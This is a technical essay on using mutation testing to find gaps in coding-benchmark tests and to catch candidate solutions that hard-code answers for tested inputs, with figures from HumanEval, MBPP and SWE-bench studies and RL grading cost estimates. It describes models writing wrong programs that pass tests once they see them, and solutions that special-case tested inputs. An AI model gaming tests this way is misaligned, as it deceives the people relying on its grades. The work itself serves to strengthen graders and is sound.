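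The trusted answer is harder to get. Testers call the problem of telling correct from incorrect behavior for a given input the oracle problem, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) surveys ways to address it. A common shortcut is to assume that the current program is right and record whatever it does as the expected behavior. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) points out that such tests can catch future breakage but no existing bug, because they have to pass on the current code. For A, the shortcut would produce a test that passes only if the program reports 9 as prime.

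Comparing two versions of the code doesn't show which behavior is correct either. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) uses the term "weak catch" for a test that passes on the old code and fails on a proposed change. The change may have introduced a bug or altered the tested behavior on purpose.

Asking a language model for the answer is risky if it can see the candidate. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* planted faults in 145 code changes from three Python projects and had a model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests required the faulty behavior, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. This is partly because the model had up to six rounds to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code. Even so, it's safer to get the answer from a source that hasn't seen the candidate.

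Many coding tasks come with such a source, the reference solution. A and its repaired mutant disagree on 9, which a correct reference solution classifies as not prime, so A is wrong. B and its mutant disagree on 5, and B is right on that input. A's wrong answer on a valid input proves that A is incorrect, but B's right answer means only that B has passed a seventh test.

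## How many mutants get past the test suites of code benchmarks, and where do they sit?

Several research teams have mutated the reference solutions to well-known coding benchmarks and counted the mutants that pass the tests. Because they started from reference solutions, their results are about the benchmarks' tests rather than the programs that models submit.

Some teams report a mutation score, which shows how well the tests catch a typical small change. Others count the tasks with at least one surviving mutant, which shows how often someone looking for a gap could find one. A test suite can kill most mutants and still have a gap, so the second figure usually looks much worse.

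### Short functions

Kiele and colleagues worked with 164 short Python problems from HumanEval and 378 from MBPP. The original test suites average 7.7 tests per problem in HumanEval and 3 in MBPP. To find out which surviving mutants were real bugs, the team also used the test suites of EvalPlus, which Jiawei Liu and three co-authors released in 2023 to catch wrong programs that the original tests accept. EvalPlus adds 80 times more tests to HumanEval and 35 times more to MBPP.

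The team ran mutmut on the reference solutions and ran the original (base) tests on each mutant, then ran the extended tests on the mutants that passed. On HumanEval, the base tests killed 1,473 of 1,778 valid mutants (82.8%), and the extended tests raised the total to 1,599 (89.9%). On MBPP, the base tests killed 1,519 of 1,911 valid mutants (79.5%), and the extended tests raised the total to 1,714 (89.7%). The percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper's table.

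About one valid mutant in six gets past HumanEval's base tests, and one in five gets past MBPP's. The extended suites have many more tests but catch only 41% of those survivors on HumanEval and 50% on MBPP, though some of the remaining survivors are equivalent mutants, which no test can catch.

The true scores may be somewhat higher, because the team's "invalid" class includes time-outs, which many tools count as kills. The team also requires a killed mutant to run without error, so the invalid class may include some mutants that crashed. If every invalid mutant counted as killed, the base tests would score 89.3% on HumanEval and 88.6% on MBPP. These are upper bounds, because mutants that don't compile shouldn't count either way. HumanEval's base tests therefore score between 83% and 89% against mutmut.

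### Mutants written to pass the tests

mutmut chooses its edits without looking at the tests. A language model that reads them first is far better at getting past them. In the experiment described earlier, the best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seeing the base tests raised the share of its mutants that passed them and then failed at least one extended test from 12.2% to 87.8% on HumanEval, and from 23.0% to 79.1% on MBPP.

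Counting only valid mutants puts these results on the same scale as mutmut's. The table shows the share of valid mutants that the tests killed, again calculated from the paper's counts.

| Source of the mutants | HumanEval, base tests | HumanEval, base and extended | MBPP, base tests | MBPP, base and extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mutmut | 82.8% | 89.9% | 79.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without the tests | 87.2% | 99.4% | 70.9% | 94.6% |
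| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the base tests in view | 2.5% | 94.3% | 0.6% | 84.3% |

The same HumanEval base tests kill most edits that mutmut makes, but only 4 of the 157 valid mutants that a model wrote to get past them. A mutation score therefore depends heavily on where the mutants come from and means little without that information.

The first two rows are the better guide when a model misunderstands a problem, because its mistakes then have nothing to do with the tests. The last row is more relevant if the model has worked out what the tests check. The extended tests do well in that row partly because Gemini never saw them.

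Weaker models got bugs past the tests less often, but showing them the tests still helped. GPT 4.1 Mini, the weakest of the five, produced a confirmed bug for 31.7% of HumanEval problems when shown the tests and 5.5% when not.

Kiele and colleagues also let two Gemini models retry up to twice after being told what had gone wrong. With these retries and access to the base tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a confirmed bug for 163 of the 164 HumanEval problems under one prompt and for 366 of the 378 MBPP problems under another. So for nearly every problem in both benchmarks, the base tests accept at least one wrong program close to the reference solution.

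Retries also made up for much of the disadvantage of not seeing the tests. Without the tests in the prompt, retries raised Gemini's success rate on HumanEval from 12.2% to 83.5%. The feedback gradually revealed the tests, because it showed the model which input its mutant had failed and the expected output. A reward in training usually reveals only whether the program passed, but a model may receive it many times for the same problem.

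These bugs often affect more than a single odd input. When the models could see the tests, the median bug failed roughly 10% to 30% of the extended tests, depending on the model and prompt. These percentages don't translate directly into a share of everyday inputs, because EvalPlus generates its tests to expose mistakes. A few mutants passed even the extended tests, and a manual review of those from Gemini found that most were real bugs.

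### Patches to real software

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The grading tests come from the pull requests that fixed those issues. Developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, and had no reason to anticipate every way another fix could be wrong.

Li, Xu and colleagues built a system called PROBE to look for gaps in these tests. For each task, it applies the 32 mutation rules described earlier to the reference patch and asks GPT-5-mini for ten more mutants. The model gets the issue, the reference patch and the tests, so it can target behavior that the tests don't check. PROBE then removes duplicates, cosmetic changes and mutants that a language model judges equivalent, and runs the tests on the remaining mutants.

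| | Rule-based mutants | Model-written mutants | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 209 | 1,915 | – |
| Tasks with at least one survivor | 50 (10.0%) | 380 (76.0%) | 385 (77.0%) |

Li, Xu and colleagues don't report how many mutants they tested, so there is no overall mutation score to compare with HumanEval's. For the model-written mutants, the survival rate was at least roughly 38%, since 1,915 survived out of 5,000 (ten per task). Filters removed some of the 5,000 before testing, so the rate among tested mutants must be higher.

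The 77% figure probably overestimates how many tasks have a real gap, because some survivors may still be equivalent to the reference patch. PROBE's next step gives a firmer figure by using a language model to write new tests. It keeps a test only if at least one survivor fails it and the reference patch passes it, both as written and when rewritten without changing its behavior, for instance by renaming variables. This left tests for 211 tasks, and two further runs gave 214 and 203. So a working test confirms a gap in about 42% of the tasks. For the other tasks with survivors, either the mutants are equivalent or the model didn't find the right test.

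The rule-based figure looks too low. In the 211 tasks with new tests, the original tests ran on average only 40.8% of the lines in the patched code, and a test can't kill a mutant on a line it never runs. With up to ten attempts per rule, PROBE should have found rule-based survivors in many more than 50 tasks. One of its filters drops mutants that change code outside the patch's edits, which may explain part of the difference, but the team doesn't report how many mutants each filter removed.

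### Where the survivors are

More than half of PROBE's survivors involve conditions. Of the 209 rule-based survivors, 109 change a condition or other true-or-false logic, and 55 of those set a condition to False. Of the 1,915 model-written survivors, 1,040 (54.3%) change a condition.

These counts of survivors don't show that a changed condition is more likely to survive than a changed sum, for example. Patches may simply contain many conditions. The prompt for model-written mutants also lists condition changes first among its suggestions.

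The two rules that set a condition to a fixed value are fairer to compare, because both apply to the same places and are tried equally often. Setting a condition to False left 55 surviving mutants, while setting it to True left 16. The tests therefore passed more often when the code for a true condition never ran than when the code for a false condition never ran.

Li, Xu and colleagues take the 55 as a sign that the tests never exercise many of these branches. That is likely, but such a mutant can also survive when tests enter the branch, as the guard-off mutant for program B's cache does.

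The opposite edit, making the guard always true, is better at revealing an untested general branch because it sends every input to the special case. In program A, replacing `n in TABLE` with `True` changes none of the six results, because the table has an answer for every tested number. In program B, replacing `n in CACHE` with `True` makes the function report every number as prime, so the tests for 1, 4 and 25 fail. PROBE's 16 survivors of this kind suggest that reference patches seldom look like program A. This isn't surprising, since the patches were written to fix the software rather than to satisfy a grader.

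To find out why mutants survived, two authors examined a random sample of 77 tasks and sorted them into four groups. They initially disagreed on only three tasks.

| What the tests miss | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other valid inputs | 43 (55.8%) | A fix passes several security settings to another program, and the test tries only one of them |
| An alternative path through the patch | 15 (19.5%) | A fix covers both a custom method and the default, and the test uses only the custom one |
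| Properties of the result | 13 (16.9%) | A function should return page objects, and the test checks only their contents |
| The surrounding environment | 6 (7.8%) | A fix sets a password variable, and the test never starts with one already set |

The second group is the closest to an unconstrained general branch. Its example is django-11095, a task from the web framework Django. The fix adds a method, `get_inlines()`, that developers can override, and Django should use its default behavior if they don't. The test supplies a custom version and checks that Django uses it, so a mutant can break the default without failing the test. Most developers would never write a custom version, so they would use the untested default.

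If the sample is representative, about 15% of all 500 tasks have a surviving mutant on an alternative path like this. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 77 cases. Allowing for sampling error alone, these tasks could make up anywhere from about 12% to 30% of the tasks with survivors.

Under the four conditions for a kill, tests that skip alternative paths fail to reach the changed code, and tests that check the result incompletely fail to reveal an error. Missing inputs can cause a failure at any of the first three conditions.

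### Two stored values in place of a rule

A mutant from *SWE-ABS* shows how small an untested difference can be. The task, astropy-14365, is to fix a reader for a plain-text data format in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The format uses the word "NO" to mark a missing value. It is case-insensitive, but the reader accepted only capital letters.

The reference patch converts each value to capitals before comparing it:

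```python
if v.upper() == "NO":
```

The mutant compares the value with two fixed strings:

```python
if v == "NO" or v == "no":
```

The tests use only "NO" and "no", so both versions pass. The mutant fails on "No" and "nO" because it sends them to code that expects a number. The mutation replaced a rule that covers all four spellings with a list of the two in the tests, much like the table in program A.

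The mutant came from a language model instructed to write a wrong patch that passes. It shows that the tests would accept such a program, but it isn't evidence that any model has submitted one. Submitted patches have, however, passed because of similar gaps. In django-10973, the reference patch converts a database password to text before handing it to another program. The tests use only passwords that are already text, and *SWE-ABS* found 25 submitted patches that left out the conversion and passed. *PROBE* used the same task as its example of a missing environment, which is a different gap in the same small set of tests.

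If a model submitted the two-string version of the Astropy fix, mutating that candidate probably wouldn't expose the problem, which is that the program lacks a rule. A mutation tool can only change code that is there, and the tests constrain all of that code. Removing either comparison should make a test fail, since the tests include both spellings. So should breaking the code for ordinary numbers, since data files are full of them. Comparing the candidate with the reference solution does expose the difference, which is a good reason to mutate both.

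### Tests that models write

People wrote most of the tests discussed so far. Many new tasks have no human-written tests, but a model can write tests for them. Two benchmarks use mutants to measure how good model-written tests are.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents written specifications for 165 applications and asked for a complete test suite for each. It then ran the suites on an average of 74 mutants per application, each breaking one requirement. Claude Opus 5's suites killed 55.5% of the mutants and GPT-6 Astra's killed 50.1%. The other four models' suites killed between 19.3% and 37.9%.

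Most of the tests were correct. On the reference programs, 96.1% of Claude Opus 5's tests passed, as did 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's. When the same two models wrote the applications from the same specifications, their programs passed about 92% and 93% of the reference tests. The models seem to understand the requirements but test too few combinations of inputs. For example, one specification requires a `run` command to accept several file paths. GPT 5.6 Sol's test used only one path, so a mutant that ignored the second path survived.

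The reference test suites score 100% on this benchmark because the team kept a mutant only if a particular reference test killed it. The mutants are also deliberately narrow, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. A score of 55.5% here is therefore not comparable with the 82.8% that HumanEval's tests score against mutmut's mutants.

In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made 2,636 mutants from the reference solutions to 800 repository tasks, including all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. They tested seven models, mostly from 2025, on the SWE-bench Verified tasks. When the models wrote tests from scratch, Claude Sonnet 4.5's suites killed 63.7% of the mutants with one agent program and 71.7% with another. DeepSeek-V3.1's suites killed 36.2% and 39.1%, respectively.

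The team then compared three ways of making mutants, using the first agent program throughout.

| Tests written by | Rule-based mutants killed | Mutants from a prompt with a few examples | Mutants from a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 69.5% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.9% | 52.9% | 36.2% |
| Average of all seven models | 71.0% | 55.0% | 39.8% |

The two models look almost equal on rule-based mutants but are more than 27 points apart on the agent's mutants, so easy mutants can hide large differences between test suites. However, part of the drop comes from how the team selected the agent's mutants. They had a model write ten test suites for each task and favored the mutants that got past more than three of them, so those mutants were already hard for model-written tests.

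### Benchmarks that have gone out of use

Most of the repository results come from SWE-bench Verified, which is no longer a current measure of the best models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it, because models had seen some of the tasks and solutions during training and because some tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

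Most of those flaws make tests reject correct programs, which is the opposite of letting a mutant survive. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details of the reference solution and rejected other correct programs. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

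A test suite can be both too strict and too lenient, rejecting a correct program over a name while accepting a wrong one that handles only a single input. Mutation scores don't reveal excessive strictness and may even rise with it, since a test that checks for the exact details of the reference solution is very good at killing mutants.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are also broken, and the company withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

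Tests that check too little were only part of that problem. NeuronFeed reports that human reviewers flagged tests with low coverage in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's automated reviewers flagged them in 4.1%. Human reviewers may well miss many such gaps. *SWE-ABS* added tests to 150 sampled SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and in 97 of them at least one solution that had passed before then failed.

These problems don't invalidate the mutation results. A model's memory of its training data could help it write better mutants, but it doesn't affect whether a given mutant passes a fixed set of tests. However, the results describe particular, aging test suites, and newer benchmarks may have better or worse tests.

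### A perfect score on the reference solution

These scores come from mutating the reference solution, but the tests may run very different code in a candidate solution. This is the scores' biggest limitation, and it would remain even with perfect benchmarks.

Suppose the reference solution to the primality task is program B without its cache. The six grading tests kill all six of the earlier edits to its loop, for a mutation score of 100%, but none of the same edits to program A's loop. This is because 2, 3, 4, 17 and 25 all go through the loop in the reference solution, while program A returns their answers from its table before reaching the loop.

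The same thing can happen with any fixed set of tests, however high its reference score, if a candidate has a table of the tested inputs. Adding tests helps only if their inputs aren't already in the table. A test for 9 would expose A, but not a version of A with 9 in its table.

The score can also mislead in the other direction. With its cache, B is as correct as the reference solution, but the tests kill only 80% of its killable edits, compared with 100% for the reference. A reference solution may also have a fallback that no test enters, while a candidate handles every input with one piece of code that the tests check thoroughly. The reference's low score would then make the candidate look less well tested than it is.

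Reference scores are most useful when candidates resemble the reference solution. In a Django example from Li, Xu and colleagues, a fix changes the text that one function produces, so a second function that reads the text has to change too. The tests check only the first function, so they miss a mutant that breaks the second function in the reference patch. For the same reason, they missed a patch from the coding agent Trae that never updated the second function.

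*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) identifies a similar limit. It examined whether mutation scores indicate how well tests written by 11 language models detect real bugs. It found that the scores can be informative when the program is reasonably certain to be free of bugs and the aim is to catch mistakes in later changes. A good reference solution comes close to meeting the first condition, but a candidate solution does not, because the grader doesn't yet know whether it has bugs.

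A reference score is also the same for every candidate, so it can't distinguish A from B. A grader has to mutate A to learn that no test depends on A's loop.

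## How much noise do equivalent mutants add, and how can it be cut?

When a grader mutates a candidate, some survivors will be equivalent mutants, which provide no information about the tests. One of program B's two survivors was equivalent. Recognizing this took a short argument about divisors, and nobody will work through such arguments for thousands of candidates.

### Why no procedure finds them all

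Suppose a tool could always tell whether a mutant is equivalent. Take any program Q and write this function around it:

```python
def f(x):
    if finishes_within(Q, x):   # run Q for at most x steps
        return 1
    return 0
```

A mutant could return 0 in both places. If Q never finishes, the first `return` never runs, so the two functions behave identically. If Q finishes after a million steps, they differ at x = 1,000,000. The tool could therefore determine whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. Papadakis, Jia and colleagues note in *Trivial Compiler Equivalence* that early research on mutation testing established that mutant equivalence is undecidable.

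Trying x = 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually exposes a mutant of `f` that behaves differently, but matching outputs can't prove that a mutant is equivalent unless they cover every allowed input. That is feasible when the task states a small range of inputs. If the task description limits n to between 1 and 10,000, for example, a grader can run the original and the mutant on all 10,000 values.

A proof can also show that a particular mutant is equivalent. Edit 6 gives program B's loop one extra divisor, r + 1, where r is the square root of n, rounded down. The edit is equivalent because this divisor is smaller than n for every n that reaches the loop, so it can't reject a prime. For n ≥ 3, (n − 1)² is greater than n, so r is less than n − 1 and r + 1 is less than n. For n = 2, r + 1 equals n, but 2 is in the cache and never reaches the loop.

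The last step is hard for a tool because the edit's equivalence depends on a set of three numbers defined elsewhere in the program.

### A small share of all mutants, a larger share of survivors

Kiele and colleagues cite an estimate that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent, and *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* gives a range of 4% to 39%. These are shares of all mutants, but a grader looks only at those that survive the tests. Equivalent mutants make up a larger share of the survivors, because the tests have removed many of the real faults and none of the equivalent mutants.

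Suppose 100 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 800. Half of the 200 survivors are then noise. If a fraction e of all mutants are equivalent and the tests kill a fraction k, the equivalent share of the survivors is e ÷ (1 − k). With e at 10%, that gives:

| Mutants killed | Survivors that are equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% |

Better tests therefore make the list of survivors noisier. Schuler and Zeller (2012), in *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, examined 140 survivors from seven Java programs, all in code that the tests ran. They either wrote a test to kill each one or concluded that it was equivalent. Of the 140, 63 (45%) were equivalent, with shares from 25% to 70% in individual programs. Equivalent mutants made up only 7.39% of all mutants, including killed ones. In an earlier experiment on a single program, Grün,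 Schuler and Zeller (2009), in *The Impact of Equivalent Mutants*, found that 8 of 20 mutants were equivalent.

A larger and more recent study arrived at lower figures. Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, spent over 160 hours checking 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects. They estimate that in the median project, 2.97% of all mutants are equivalent. Their counts also show how much depends on whether the tests run the mutated code:

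| Mutants checked | Equivalent | Range across projects |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in code that tests run | 192 of 1,289 (15%) | 8% to 24% |
| Mutants in code that no test runs | 23 of 703 (3%) | 1% to 7% |

The two studies used different projects, test suites and mutation operators, so the gap between 45% and 15% isn't surprising. The second row of the table applies to an untested general branch. No test kills any mutant there, so k is zero and equivalent mutants make up only their background share of the survivors.

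Most of the noise comes from branches that the tests check well. If the tests kill nine of a loop's ten mutants, the tenth may well be equivalent. But if all ten survive, they are very unlikely to all be equivalent unless their equivalence has a common cause, which special cases in the code can create.

### How special cases create equivalent mutants

A hard-coded base case can make an edit to the code after it equivalent, just as B's cache does for edit 6.

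Redundant shortcuts also produce equivalent mutants. Many Java `equals` methods start by returning true if an object is being compared with itself. If the rest of the method is correct, it would return true anyway, so deleting the shortcut affects only speed. This pattern is so common that a rule Kushigian and colleagues wrote for it removed 1,078 mutants from 19 projects.

B's cache is redundant in the same way, so its guard-off mutant is equivalent. A grader shouldn't discard that mutant as noise, because its equivalence means that the loop and the cache give the same results. The mutant is equivalent only if speed is ignored, as Kushigian and colleagues do by ruling out tests that measure time.

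A fallback that no valid input can reach causes more trouble. Suppose a task asks for the number of days in a given month, ignoring leap years, and a candidate looks up the month in a table of 12 entries and ends with `return 0` for anything else. Every mutant of that last line survives, even one that raises an error. Program A gives the same results, but here the table is a complete and correct solution. To tell the two apart, the grader has to look for a valid input that reaches the fallback, such as 9 for program A. No such input exists for the month table.

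Only about 2% of the equivalent mutants Kushigian and colleagues found were in unreachable code. They studied developers' projects, and candidates with many defensive defaults would have more such mutants.

Finally, a mutant may differ only on inputs that the task excludes. If an edit changes B's guard from `n < 2` to `n == 1`, the program reports 0 as prime and crashes on negative numbers. The task description determines whether this mutant is equivalent (n must be at least 1) or has a bug (n can be any whole number).

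### Mutants that a model writes

Equivalent mutants are much rarer when a capable model writes the mutants and sees the tests. With their main prompt, 65 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's mutants passed both the base tests and the much larger extended tests. Kiele and colleagues checked all of them by hand:

| Verdict | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Real bug that the extended tests miss | 49 |
| Ambiguous, because the task doesn't define the right answer | 7 |
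| Equivalent: a different method with the same results | 5 |
| Equivalent: wrong only on inputs the task excludes | 3 |
| Equivalent: identical code or a cosmetic change | 1 |

One ambiguous case is a task to merge three dictionaries, with no rule for which value to keep when two of them share a key. A single author did all the labeling, and some of the verdicts are debatable. For example, one of the 49 "real bugs" is in a task to count a substring's occurrences in a string, where the tests don't include an empty substring. A second reader might have called that case ambiguous too.

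Nine out of 65 is 14%, but this overstates the noise for a grader who has only the base tests. The same prompt produced another 443 mutants that passed the base tests but failed an extended test, which shows they weren't equivalent. So of the 508 mutants that passed the base tests, only 2% were equivalent.

This is largely because the prompt requires a bug that appears on valid inputs, and the model can use the problem statement to work out whether its change causes one. mutmut applies its rules regardless of what the program is for. Kiele and colleagues didn't review mutmut's survivors, but at most about 59% of those on HumanEval and 50% on MBPP can be equivalent, because the extended tests killed the rest.

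A model asked to introduce a bug doesn't always do so. *SWE-ABS* describes a mutant of a patch to Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. According to the model's explanation, the mutant broke the distinction between major and minor grid lines, but *SWE-ABS* reports that it differed from the reference patch only in lacking a comment.

### Edits that are rarely equivalent

A grader can avoid much of the noise by choosing which kinds of edits to make. In Schuler and Zeller's sample, 56% of the surviving edits to constants and arithmetic were equivalent, compared with 27% of those that negated a condition or removed a method call. Some operators are worse still, such as an old one that replaces an expression with its absolute value, which does nothing if the expression is never negative. Modern tools have dropped that operator, according to Kushigian and colleagues.

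Extreme mutants of the general branch are seldom equivalent. A mutant that raises an error at the start of the branch is equivalent only if no valid input reaches the branch, or if other code catches the error and produces the same answer. A mutant that replaces the branch's result with a constant is equivalent only if the branch already returns that constant for every valid input that reaches it.

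This is another reason to try two different constants. A branch that some valid input reaches can't always return both, so if both mutants survive and the program uses the branch's result, at least one of them exposes a real gap in the tests.

### Comparing the code

The simplest filter parses the original and the mutant into syntax trees, ignores comments and formatting, gives local variables standard names, and compares the trees. If they match, the mutant is equivalent. This would catch the Matplotlib mutant and other cosmetic changes that models produce. It catches almost nothing from a rule-based tool, because every edit such a tool makes is meant to change the tree.

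Kushigian and colleagues wrote ten rules to detect common kinds of equivalent mutants. One rule uses the fact that a list's length is never negative, so `size != 0` and `size > 0` mean the same thing. Another discards mutants that change a starting value the program always overwrites before reading. The rules caught 63 (29%) of the 215 equivalent mutants that the team had found by hand.

One of these rules treats the shortcut in an `equals` method as redundant by assuming that the rest of the method is correct. That is reasonable for established software, but it would be risky for checking candidates, because the grader is trying to find out whether the special case and the general branch agree. The same assumption would make program A's table look redundant.

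An optimizing compiler can detect some equivalent mutants. Papadakis and colleagues compile the original and the mutant with one, which removes many differences that have no effect. If the resulting machine code is identical, the mutant is safe to discard. This method caught about 30% of the 990 equivalent mutants that people had identified by hand in 18 C programs.

The method also finds mutants that duplicate each other. In six large C programs, at least 21% of the mutants were duplicates, so including them in the mutation score counts some changes more than once.

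This method catches more equivalent mutants when the compiler optimizes more. On Kushigian and colleagues' 215 Java mutants, it caught 7 (3%) with the standard compiler and 11 (5%) with an additional optimizer. Python's standard compiler also does little optimization, so the method probably catches few equivalent mutants in Python.

Neither the ten rules nor a typical compiler would recognize edit 6 in program B as equivalent, since the proof needs facts about square roots and primes. Constraint solvers are better suited to such reasoning. The conditions for killing a mutant are written as mathematical constraints, and the solver checks whether any input can satisfy them. Papadakis and colleagues cite work from the 1990s in which this method detected an average of 47% of equivalent mutants, though only in programs of up to 29 lines. Commercial programs are much longer, but many benchmark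 functions fit within that limit.

### Asking a language model

A language model can judge equivalence without a formal proof. *SWE-ABS* collects three model judgments on each mutant and takes the majority vote, which matched the human label on 98 of 100 randomly sampled mutants.

That agreement rate is impressive, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 100 mutants were equivalent. If only five were, a judge that called every mutant different would have been right 95 times. The filter's value depends on how well it identifies equivalent mutants, which the overall agreement rate doesn't show.

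More detailed results exist for older models. *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Tian, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested several approaches on 3,302 pairs of Java methods and their mutants. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, adds 1,088 pairs in C and three newer models. It measures accuracy with an F1 score. For each class, "equivalent" and "different", the score combines how often a judge is right when it assigns that label with the share of mutants in that class that it finds. The two classes count equally.

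On the Java pairs, the results were:

| Judge | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Answering "different" every time | 46% |
| Comparing compiled code, with an additional optimizer | 51% |
| GPT-4, asked for a bare yes or no | 54% |
| UniXCoder, a small code model fine-tuned on half of the pairs | 87% |

The score in the first row is calculated from the make-up of the test set, in which 85% of the pairs are not equivalent. GPT-4 did only slightly better than this calculated score. The score for compiled code is unfairly low, because the study counts every pair that fails to compile as a wrong answer.

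These figures are a poor guide to what a judge could do now. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and the prompt told it to answer only yes or no, so it could not write out any reasoning. UniXCoder's score probably overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar code, because the researchers split the pairs at random and the training and test sets therefore contain different mutants of the same 19 programs.

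Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Papadakis and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which testers judged 25 equivalent and 25 killable mutants and were right about 80% of the time. They mistook equivalent mutants for killable ones in 12% of cases and killable mutants for equivalent ones in 8%. Human review is also slow, and Schuler and Zeller took about 15 minutes per mutant on average and over two hours for one of them.

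Treating a mutant as equivalent when it changes the program's behavior hides a gap in the tests, while failing to recognize an equivalent mutant gives the grader a false alarm. A model judge can make either mistake, but matching compiled code can only cause false alarms.

### Running both programs

Schuler and Zeller compared how often each line ran during the tests in the original and in the mutant. If the counts differ, the mutant is less likely to be equivalent, even if every test passes. Of the mutants this method picked out, 75% were not equivalent, compared with 55% of the whole sample. The method found 56% of the non-equivalent mutants.

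This method doesn't work on an untested branch. If no test runs the mutated line, the mutant can't change any counts, so all the mutants of program A's loop would look equivalent.

A grader can get around this problem by generating many new valid inputs, running the original and the mutant on each, and comparing the outputs. This doesn't require correct answers, since the grader only checks whether the two programs agree. If a program's output is random or time-dependent, the grader first has to fix the random seed and the clock.

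If a candidate and its mutant give different outputs on even one input, the mutant isn't equivalent, and the grader can check the candidate against the reference solution on that input. If the grader tries inputs in order from 1, program A and its mutant with the higher bound first differ at 6, so the grader wouldn't have to search for long.

If no disagreement turns up, the result is less clear. If the two programs differ on a fraction p of the inputs that a generator produces, then N independent inputs all miss the difference with probability

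(1 − p)^N.

When p is 1%, 300 inputs miss it about 5% of the time. When p is 0.01%, they miss it 97% of the time.

The choice of inputs can matter more than their number. The Astropy mutant that accepts only "NO" and "no" differs from the reference patch on just two spellings, "No" and "nO". Random text would hardly ever contain either as a separate value, but a generator that takes words from the existing tests and varies their capitalization would find the difference almost immediately.

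In Kiele and colleagues' study, the extended tests compared each mutant with the reference solution on many more inputs than the base tests did. Of the 508 Gemini mutants that had passed the base tests, the extended tests showed that 443 (87%) differed from the reference. But at least 49 of the remaining 65 were real bugs, so labeling all 65 "equivalent" because no test found a difference would have been wrong for at least three-quarters of them. It is safer to record such mutants as undecided.

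It is much easier to tell whether a mutant is equivalent when it targets an untested general branch. If the mutant raises an uncaught error at the start of the branch, its result differs from the original's on every input that reaches the branch and has an answer in the original. The fraction p is then roughly the share of valid inputs that get past the guards. In program A, every number outside a table of six gets past them, so almost any new input will expose the difference. For the table of months, p is zero, and trying all 12 months proves it.

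## What does the check cost at the scale of reinforcement learning?

Mutating one short function takes less than a minute of processor time, but a training run produces thousands of solutions per step, and every mutant needs its own test run. Nobody appears to have published how much processor time it takes to grade candidate solutions by mutating them during training, so it has to be estimated from measurements of benchmarks, test servers and other training runs.

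### An estimate for one training step

The processor time for one step is

C = N × p × s × m × t

where:

- N is the number of solutions the model submits in the step;
- p is the share that pass every grading test (the rest already get no reward, so there is no need to check them);
- s is the share of those passing solutions that the grader selects for checking;
- m is the number of mutants per selected solution;
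- t is the processor time needed to make and test one mutant.

Suppose the model submits 8,192 solutions and 40% pass, which leaves 3,277. Values for m and t can come from Kiele and colleagues, who ran mutmut on the HumanEval reference solutions. It made about 18 mutants per problem and took about 2.4 seconds per mutant. The 2.4 seconds is elapsed time, treated here as time on one processor.

| What the grader checks | Mutants | Time at 2.4 s each | Time at 120 s each |
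|---|---|---|---|
| All passing solutions, 18 mutants each | 58,982 | 39 hours | 1,966 hours |
| A tenth of them, 18 mutants each | 5,898 | 4 hours | 197 hours |
| The same tenth, one extreme mutant each | 328 | 13 minutes | 11 hours |

The last column represents tests of real software projects. Its 120 seconds is the time limit *SWE-ABS* sets for a test run, so most runs should finish sooner.

One tenth is the assumed share of solutions that have a suspicious special case, such as a stored answer to a tested input. Finding them with a separate traced run of the tests on all 3,277 solutions would take about 2.2 hours at 2.4 seconds each, ten times as long as running the 328 extreme mutants. Recording the trace during the original grading run avoids the separate run but slows down grading for every solution, including those that fail.

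The check costs little for short functions. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that Amazon uses to run and grade coding agents during training. It gives a list price of $4.752 an hour for a machine with 96 virtual processors, or about 5 cents per processor-hour. At that price, the 39 processor-hours cost about $2 per step.

Repository tasks cost far more, partly because each test run needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with the project's software installed. Amazon's sandboxes usually reserve 8 GB of memory each, so only 21 fit on such a machine. The 1,966 hours would then cost about $445 per step, or $445,000 over a thousand steps.

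### Measured batch sizes and test times

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, gives real values for batch size and testing capacity. When the model trained on competitive programming problems, each step had 2,048 solutions, 16 for each of 128 problems. A server with 384 processor cores graded them in 427.2 seconds. Grading each step therefore took at most 46 core-hours, or about 80 core-seconds per solution, and less if some cores were idle.

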